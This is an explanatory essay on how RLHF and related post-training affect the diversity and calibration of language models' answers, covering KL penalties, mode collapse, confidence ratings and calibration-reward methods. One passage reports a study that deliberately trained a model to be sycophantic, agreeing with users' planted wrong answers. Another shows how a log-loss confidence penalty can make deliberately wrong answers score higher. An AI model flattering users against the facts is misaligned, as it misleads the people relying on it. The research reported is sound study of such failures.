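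Textbooks often describe forward KL as "mass-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking". The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Minimising the forward divergence gives a wide curve that covers both peaks and the empty valley between them, because this divergence heavily penalises missing a peak. The reverse divergence penalises placing probability in the valley, so minimising it gives a narrow curve on one peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes RLHF's loss of diversity to its use of the reverse divergence, and proposes a method that approximates the forward divergence instead.

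GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the illustration depends on the bell curve, which cannot have two peaks. A model flexible enough to represent the target can reach it by minimising either divergence, since both are zero only there. Either one leads to a 46/54 split if that is the target, or to almost all B if the target is almost all B. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but their capacity is finite, so the choice of divergence may still make some difference.

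Reversing the direction of the *penalty* does something different again, because it changes the target. If the developer subtracts β times the divergence from *q*₀ to *q*, the optimum is

β *q*₀(*x*) / (Λ − *r*(*x*)),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This assumes that the reference model can produce the best answer.) GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, maximising this objective does not amount to minimising a forward divergence to any fixed target. For the 70/30 prompt with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, the two penalties give these optimal probabilities of A:

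| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.007 |

With both penalties, A's share goes to zero as β shrinks, and the ratio stays at 70 to 30 if the rewards are equal, so a forward penalty does not guarantee diversity. But the forward penalty, like log-loss, becomes infinite if A is dropped entirely, and A's share falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, as it does with the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, A would appear three or four times on average in fifty sampled answers with the forward penalty, and almost certainly never with the reverse one.

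A developer could minimise the forward divergence to *q*\* by training with log-loss on texts drawn from *q*\*. Drawing such texts is impractical, but GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some existing methods can be viewed as approximating this approach. These methods sample many answers, keep those with high rewards and fine-tune the model on them.

### How training can lose answers that the optimum keeps

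GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. The optimum preserves the base model's ratio between the two numbers, but with the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model had favoured.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss to expected reward itself. Let the *advantage* of an answer be its reward minus the model's current average reward. They show that, when training follows the gradient of expected reward and every answer has its own logit,

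rate of change of ln [*q*(A)/*q*(B)] = *q*(A) × advantage of A − *q*(B) × advantage of B.

The probabilities appear because the program samples a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often. If two answers have equal advantages, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

The model in this example starts with 35% on correct answer A, 15% on correct answer B and 50% on a wrong answer, treated as a single outcome. If we solve the equations without a penalty, A's share of the correct answers rises from 70% to 82% when the error rate has fallen to 10%, and to 93% when it reaches 1%. This happens even though A and B earn the same reward throughout. Every mixture of A and B is optimal without a penalty, so the path of training determines which one the model ends up with.

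Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grid that has two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a popular method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Early in training, samples reached both goals, but eventually nearly 100% went to the goal with more paths, even with an entropy bonus.

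They overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable under any optimisation method. By their own equation, if all answers earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The equation also applies to only one update rule. A rule that changed each log-probability in proportion to the advantage alone would keep A and B at 70 to 30 while the wrong answer disappeared. With a KL penalty, *q*\* is the only optimum, and exact gradients don't push the model away from it. Their result is best read as describing training with little or no penalty.

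Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) studies the effect of this in a toy model with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct responses with equal rewards. Even when the two groups started out equally likely, random differences in sampling made one more common than the other, and smaller samples generally made the imbalance worse.

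They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty, some of which began with groups of unequal size. In 832 trials, one group became so rare that the program would sample it less than once per update on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates. The penalty has little effect on an answer that the program never samples. In this toy model every response has its own logit, whereas training a real network on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers, so the recovery rate may not apply there.

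Random errors lower entropy on average instead of cancelling out, because entropy is concave. Suppose a model split 50/50 between answers A and B is equally likely to move to 60/40 or 40/60. The average probability of A is unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang and colleagues prove a general version, under a concavity condition, for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples. They also note that some loss of entropy is harmless. If wrong answers are more varied than correct ones, a model that becomes more accurate will lose entropy even if it keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another.

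In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute mode collapse to the way standard methods calculate the advantage. Suppose that after "We had a", the word "wedding" gets a reward of 1 and "party" gets 0.5. The program compares each reward with a running estimate of the average. Whenever "party" lowers that estimate, the next "wedding" exceeds it and the logit for "wedding" rises again, without limit. Turner and Einhorn propose comparing each reward with the reward predicted for that word, so that updates stop once the predictions are accurate. With this change, a model that starts at 50/50 settles at about 62% "wedding".

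Commenters objected that the fluctuating estimate is not the real cause. Their objection has merit, because producing "wedding" every time maximises expected reward, so any method that succeeds in maximising it will end there. The proposed rule ends elsewhere because it changes the target as well as the update. It adds each reward to the initial logit once, which gives *q*₀ exp(*r*), the same as the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. Einhorn's experiments with a tiny network playing the prisoner's dilemma produced mixed strategies, but the strategies varied between trials and may have been drifting towards choosing at random. In a footnote, Turner says that later evidence persuaded him that RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had thought.

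### Scoring one answer at a time

A reward that scores each answer separately cannot reflect the novelist's wish for different names in two conversations. A commenter in the discussion of text-davinci-002 made the same point about RLHF. People's preferences depend on the distribution of a model's answers, for example when they generate several drafts and pick one, but the reward model takes only a prompt and one answer. The commenter thought training could still reach a sensible randomised strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

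At the optimum, the raters' judgements determine how far the reward shifts the distribution, and any pressure to keep it spread out comes from the penalty. Developers have set the strength of that penalty partly by asking people to rate single answers for accuracy. Another commenter suggested showing raters three answers at once from each model for tasks such as story ideas, and expected developers would then keep the model closer to the reference.

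### Choosing a different target

Several newer methods make the reward depend on how probable an answer is under the reference model or the model in training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), which sets a reward threshold for good answers and uses the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. Every good answer then receives the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the anchor is than that answer under the reference model. With β = 0.01 and both answers above the threshold, A is the anchor, and B's reward becomes 1.0 + 0.01 × ln(7/3), or about 1.008. The optimum is then exactly 50/50 between A and B, instead of over 99.9% on B.

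On the task of outputting 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often. On creative chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer with MARA and a forward penalty, compared with 3.96 with GRPO. Both averages have standard errors of about 0.25, so chance could explain part of the gap. The target is also designed to ignore differences among good answers, which would be a mistake if B really were better than A.

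Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by the answer's current probability so that common answers no longer receive more total reinforcement. Without a KL penalty, the target distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, regardless of its probability under the reference model. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1 would get probabilities of about 48% and 52%. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid solutions, and measured how many of those solutions appeared in the trained model's samples.

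| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL, introduced by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, also trains a model to match a distribution set by the rewards. It adapts an approach that treats probability as a flow through the steps of an answer and balances the flow so that better answers get more of it. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks here, but the developers of a competing method ran these comparisons, and FlowRL might do better with settings chosen by its own developers.

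Other methods aim to preserve the reference model's variety among correct answers. Huang and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can still learn to stop giving wrong ones. In their mathematics experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, this allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved similar variety. Li, Galhotra and Cardie store varied correct solutions from the base model. When one becomes less likely than it was originally, they train the model on it with log-loss.

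Making probabilities proportional to rewards works best when wrong answers get no reward. If two good answers got a reward of 1 each and a thousand poor ones got 0.1 each, the target would put 98% of the probability on the poor ones. Inverse probability scaling also requires estimating each answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. That is feasible for a puzzle with a short list of solutions, but two sampled essays are almost never identical, so someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer.

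## What measurements show after post-training

We can't predict how a particular assistant behaves from the formula for the RLHF optimum, because companies seldom publish β or the scale of their rewards, and training may stop well short of the optimum. Researchers have instead compared models' calibration and the variety of their sampled answers before and after post-training.

### GPT-4 before and after

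The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, one of the multiple-choice collections that Kadavath and colleagues used, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. The report's plots cover the probabilities of all four letters, so they test more of the forecast than the usual ECE, which uses only the top answer. The post-trained model's plot is labelled "ppo", for *proximal policy optimisation*, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

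OpenAI found that post-training hardly changed the model's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. If the post-trained model still ranks the answers as well as before, the error is in the size of its probabilities, and recalibrating them could correct much of it.

The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. The base model had done only slightly better there than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. One of the questions asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and many texts repeat the proverb that you can't. A forecast that matches those texts gives the proverb a high probability, as in the lightning example, so moving away from the log-loss optimum can make a model more truthful. (OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

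These figures are old and cover one model on one test. OpenAI disclosed so little about the training that outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from instruction tuning and how much from RLHF.

### How general the damage is

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, and cites the GPT-4 figures. It also says that instruction-tuned models are markedly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. This suggests that some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format, which has little to do with rewards.

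Nakkiran and colleagues also tested post-trained versions of many of the base models they studied. Many were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. When the post-trained models reasoned step by step, however, they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. The theory that predicts calibration in base models applies only to training with a proper loss, so it neither predicts calibration after RLHF nor rules it out.

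In this test, a model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that agree. If a model answers "1871" in all 50 samples for the official's birth year, its confidence is 1. If it gives a single answer in all samples for every question of this kind and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is 0.3. A model whose sampled answers to factual questions vary too little is therefore also overconfident. This connection doesn't hold for names in a story, because no single name is correct.

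For *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) chose four models partly because each was notably badly calibrated, and set aside Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration was decent. Their evidence therefore does not support their claim that poor calibration is a universal issue for models trained on human preferences. They also list one of the four, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, although its developers describe it as instruction-tuned on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. If the developers are right, Vicuna became overconfident without being trained on a reward.

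The other three models had gone through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, and the reference model gives both equal probability. Under the logistic function, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes the preferred answer (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times as likely as the other, so the model would produce it more than 99.9% of the time even though 30% of raters preferred the alternative.

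Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse* and argue that it carries over to exam questions, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. This explanation is plausible and fits the overconfidence they found in wrong answers, but they did not vary the strength of the preference training to test whether overconfidence changed with it.

### Repairing the probabilities

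Xiao and colleagues compared two ways to improve the model's calibration. They either chose a temperature that minimised ECE on separate questions or fine-tuned the model with log-loss on the correct answer letters for 3,000 exam questions. The table gives the usual ECE on 2,000 further questions from the same collections.

| Model | After preference training | With a new temperature | After log-loss fine-tuning |
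|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Changing the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. Fine-tuning removed more, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. One would expect this from a strictly proper score, since the fine-tuning penalised each model for unjustified confidence on questions like those in the test.

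When we measure all four letters instead of only the top one, however, changing the temperature worked better than fine-tuning for every model on the same questions. For OLMo 2, the average error per letter was 0.036 with a new temperature and 0.080 after fine-tuning. On science questions from a collection that neither repair had used, changing the temperature was about as good as fine-tuning or slightly better for two models by the usual ECE, and much worse for the other two. Fine-tuning is therefore the better repair for the confidence in a single answer, but these results don't show that it is better for the whole forecast.

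A second version of the fine-tuning also trained the models on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy much further, from 62% to 83% for Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, but that model's ECE was still 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. A model trained on the penalty without log-loss ended up guessing. Like a forecaster who always reports the base rate, it had an ECE near zero, but its accuracy was 25%.

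A highly accurate model can still be perfectly calibrated. If a model that is right 83% of the time gave its top letter a probability of 0.83 on every question, its accuracy would stay the same and its ECE would be zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy, which is wrong as a general claim and at most describes what their training method can reach.

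*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar recovery in Qwen3 models, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while further reinforcement learning gave 0.135 and 0.809. The extra reinforcement learning still lowered ECE slightly. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the models are no better at judging their confidence. For the open-ended tasks, they fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions, so the recovery didn't depend on people writing new answers.

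A deliberately bad reward can have little effect on calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be *sycophantic*, or to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and gained up to half a point for confident language. After 750 training steps, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't show the calibration collapse described in the paper's title.

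The comparison probably starts from a model that had already gone through post-training, so it measures the added effect of one more round of bad rewards. Sahoo calls the starting point a base model, but its ECE of 0.097 is worse than post-trained GPT-4's, and the paper describes Qwen3-8B as having "strong instruction-tuned resistance" to the planted answers. Sahoo also fitted a correction on 200 questions that rescales and mixes the log-probabilities of the four letters. On the remaining 800 questions, it lowered the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042, but lowered the untouched model's only to 0.060.

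### Confidence in words

Users see a model's stated confidence rather than its probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. On a test of common-sense questions, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, while their instruction-tuned predecessors used a wider range.

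To find out why, the researchers took pairs of answers from a test for reward models, which labels the worse answer in each pair "rejected". They attached either a high rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer and checked which version got the higher reward.

| Reward model | Good answer: higher reward for high / low confidence | Rejected answer: higher reward for high / low confidence |
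|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2,884 / 89 | 2,598 / 374 |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 2,908 / 76 | 2,785 / 177 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 1,780 / 1,205 | 1,755 / 1,222 |

Giving a good answer more reward for high confidence is reasonable, but doing the same for a rejected answer encourages a model to sound confident regardless of the answer's quality. The effect of confidence could outweigh that of quality. Without confidence ratings, the reward model ArmoRM scored the good answer higher in 2,737 pairs and the rejected one higher in 231. When the good answer had a low confidence rating and the rejected answer had a high one, ArmoRM scored the rejected answer higher in 1,754 pairs and the good one higher in 1,198.

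It is less clear that this bias damages calibration in ordinary PPO training. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Across two model families, six datasets and two kinds of prompt, PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 13 of 24 comparisons. Most of the improvements were in the Llama model, whose accuracy had risen considerably on some tests.

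Asking for confidence ratings during PPO, so that the biased reward model could affect them, tested the explanation more directly. ECE was then higher than before PPO in 15 comparisons, lower in 8 and unchanged in one. When the Llama model answered directly, its ratings also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to favour high ratings on good answers and low ratings on rejected ones. The other takes the reward for the answer without its rating, *r*, compares it with a running average *m*, and adds

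2 × (*r* − *m*) × (*s* − 0.5),

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. ECE was lower than with ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons for the first remedy and in all 24 for the second.

The added term is linear in *s*, so it is not a proper score. A model does best by stating complete confidence whenever it expects an above-average reward and none whenever it expects a below-average one. A rating of 7 out of 10 is never the best choice, just as a 70/30 forecast is never the best choice under the linear score. The remedy probably helped because the models had been so overconfident that almost any pressure towards lower ratings was an improvement.

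A low ECE also didn't always mean the ratings were useful. With the retrained reward model, Mistral-7B reached an ECE of 0.011 on one science test, where it was right 89% of the time. Its ratings were close to that base rate and hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.51).

### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by janus, reported that when text-davinci-002 was asked for a random number, it put far more probability on a few numbers than the base model did. The post attributed this collapse to RLHF, which many people at the time assumed OpenAI had used to train the model. That attribution was mistaken, but research on diversity after post-training owes much to the post.

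OpenAI's documentation later described a different method, fine-tuning the model on human-written demonstrations and on samples from OpenAI's models that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This training uses log-loss, with no reward for the model to maximise.

Log-loss can still produce narrow output if the training text is narrow. Suppose a model gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and labellers give the top rating to 10% of the A answers and 5% of the B answers. A then makes up 82% of the top-rated answers, and a model that matches them perfectly will give A 82% of the time. If developers repeated the process with each new model, A's share would reach about 99% after five rounds. Each round of training would reach its log-loss optimum, but the final model would have almost no variety. We don't know whether this happened to text-davinci-002, but its lack of variety is not evidence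 against log-loss or evidence that RLHF is harmful.

Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge compared models trained with and without RLHF in a 2023 LessWrong post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They did not find that RLHF was especially responsible for mode collapse. This leaves open whether RLHF has no effect on diversity or narrows a model's answers about as much as other fine-tuning does.

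### Separating the stages

To isolate the effect of RLHF, Kirk and colleagues compared instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B with versions that had also gone through RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They tested the models on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF helped the models handle inputs unlike those in training, but it substantially reduced the variety among outputs for the same input.

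Diversity among outputs for the same input differs from diversity *across* inputs, which compares one output for each of many inputs. A model can summarise each post in only one way and still write very different summaries of different posts. RLHF had a much smaller effect on diversity across inputs, so an evaluation that samples one answer per prompt could miss most of the loss of diversity.

Raising the KL penalty did not restore the lost diversity. The formula for the optimum predicts that a larger penalty coefficient β should bring the model closer to the reference distribution, including its spread. The failure suggests that these models were not at the optimum. It is also consistent with Li, Galhotra and Cardie's finding that a penalty does little for answers the model has stopped sampling.

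This study and the reply by Conmy and Millidge are compatible. Fine-tuning with log-loss can narrow a model's answers when the examples are narrow, and RLHF can narrow them further. How much each stage contributes depends on the data, the reward and the penalty, so a result for one model family may not hold for another.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game, and writing poems, all tasks where predictability is a fault. Base models did better on all of them. The post-trained models strongly preferred the number 7, became almost fully predictable in some positions of the games, and wrote pleasant but less original poems. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

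Results from the random-number task need careful interpretation because people asked for a random number between 1 and 10 also favour 7, so a perfect forecast of human text would favour it too. A base model that chose each number equally often would do worse at its training objective. The games are a better test of whether variety is useful, because an opponent who can predict a player's next move can exploit it.

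### Raters who like familiar text

If two answers earn equal reward, the formula keeps the reference model's ratio of 70 to 30. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) explains why the ratio might shift anyway. Human raters tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, a bias that Zhang and colleagues found in existing preference data. A reward model trained on these preferences then gives extra reward to text that was already likely.

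Suppose the learned reward is the answer's quality plus α ln *q*₀(*x*), where *q*₀ is the reference model's probability. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

*q*\*(*x*) ∝ *q*₀(*x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If the reward includes a preference for familiar text with weight α, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has weight β, training raises the reference model's odds between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. With β = 0.02, the power is 6, and the more likely answer's share rises above 99%. When the penalty is weak, even a slight preference for familiar text is enough to remove most of the variety, even if training works perfectly.

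The paper's remedy is to change the prompt so that the user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests, and more capable models benefited more. The post-trained models evidently could still produce many jokes that they rarely gave when asked for one.

Some of the gain comes from writing the jokes in one response, because the model has its first joke in context and can avoid repeating it. The paper found that asking for probabilities worked better than asking for a plain list, so the single response can't explain all of the gain. But more varied jokes do not show that the stated probabilities are accurate, and a joke has no true probability to check them against except how often people, or some other model, would tell it.

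### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning can reward answers that a program has checked, so raters' tastes play no part. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one sample, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* increased.

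Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 10% on average and the trained model solves 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% on average, but the trained model still solves 60% because its extra attempts repeat what it has already tried.

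Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce, and less likely to find some rarer ones. The study used models available in early 2025, so it doesn't establish a limit on what longer or different training can do. With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach some numerical answers by luck. The trained model is plainly better for a user who takes one answer. The loss of rarer solutions matters mainly to someone who can run many attempts and check them.

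Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that diversity could fall below the base model's even on the problems used for training. They also found that as a model converges on one approach to the problems it can already solve, its attempts at unsolved problems become less varied, which makes it less likely to find a solution.

### Whether the information is lost

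If a post-trained model answers A 99% of the time when the split between A and B should be 70/30, it may have lost the information about that split, or it may still contain it in a form that is harder to extract.

Changing the temperature is a simple test of how post-training changed the distribution. Suppose raters' preference for familiar answers has squared the odds of A over B, so that 70/30 has become 84/16. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds and restores 70/30 exactly, if A and B are single tokens. Now suppose instead that the reward was 0.1 higher for B, which at β = 0.05 turned 70/30 into 24/76. A temperature of 2 gives 36/64, and no temperature can raise A above 50%, because temperature doesn't change which answer is more likely. Undoing this change means dividing the odds of B by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which requires knowing the reward.

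By this test, much of the information about which exam answers are right survives post-training. Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration by setting the temperature to 2.5, and Xiao and colleagues removed about half of it by changing the temperature. In *Know When You're Wrong*, confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well after further reinforcement learning, with an AUROC of 0.809. Log-loss fine-tuning on a few thousand questions gives weaker evidence, because it may teach the model new facts about how often it is right rather than uncover information it already had.

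These tests used questions with one correct answer, so they don't show whether a post-trained model retains the proportions in which people name fruits or characters. Raising the temperature for a long text can turn the writing into nonsense before it restores the original mix of ideas. The results of *Verbalized Sampling* are more encouraging, but they show only that the model can still give varied answers.

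A second test is to ask models to state their confidence in words, and the results conflict. The ratings that Leng and colleagues collected predicted correctness poorly both before and after PPO, with AUROCs from about 0.49 to 0.68. But Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was usually better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, often with about half the ECE. Leng and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which may be worse at describing their own uncertainty. A large model may therefore still be able to state a reasonable probability when asked, even if RLHF has distorted its forecast.

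### A proper score inside the reward

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and *c*. With a confidence of 0.7, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong answer receives 0 − 0.49 = −0.49.

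Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. The expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A model that does this earns *p*², which rises with *p*, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. For the official's birth year, answering "1871" with confidence 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while answering "1874" with confidence 0.3 earns 0.09.

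Not every proper score works as the penalty. With log-loss, the best stated confidence is still *p*, but the expected reward for stating it becomes *p* minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of zero gets a reward of 0, because it earns no point for correctness and incurs no penalty. The table compares the options, including the Brier score on its original scale, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so doubles the penalty.

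| Probability of being correct | RLCR reward | With Brier's original scale | With log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With log-loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. The penalty therefore has to be small enough, relative to the point for a correct answer, that an honest attempt is always worthwhile. Shrinking the log penalty to a tenth of its size nearly achieves this, since a deliberately wrong answer then scores higher only if the best available answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

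Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it considerably with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. In effect, RLCR trains a model to give the "Probably" answer that the commenter on text-davinci-002 wanted, with its confidence stated as a number.

Rewarding correct answers and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence doesn't train a model to vary its answers. If "1871" has a 70% chance of being right and "1874" has a 30% chance, a model that sampled them at those rates and stated the right confidence each time would earn 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37 on average, less than the 0.49 for always giving "1871". The squared error makes the reward nonlinear in the stated confidence, but the average reward is still linear in the probabilities of the different responses,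 so the best policy is to give the same answer with the same stated confidence every time.

The added score does not reward variety where it is wanted. If every sensible name for the novelist's character counts as correct, each name earns 1 point with a stated confidence of 1. All mixtures of names then earn the same score, so the KL penalty and the path of training determine whether the model keeps its original 70/30 split or drifts to a single name, just as they did without the confidence term. A developer could instead ask the model to list several names with probabilities and score the list against the names that writers chose. With a strictly proper score, the best list would be 70/30, but the model would maximize its score by writing that same list every time, and someone would still have to draw a name from it.
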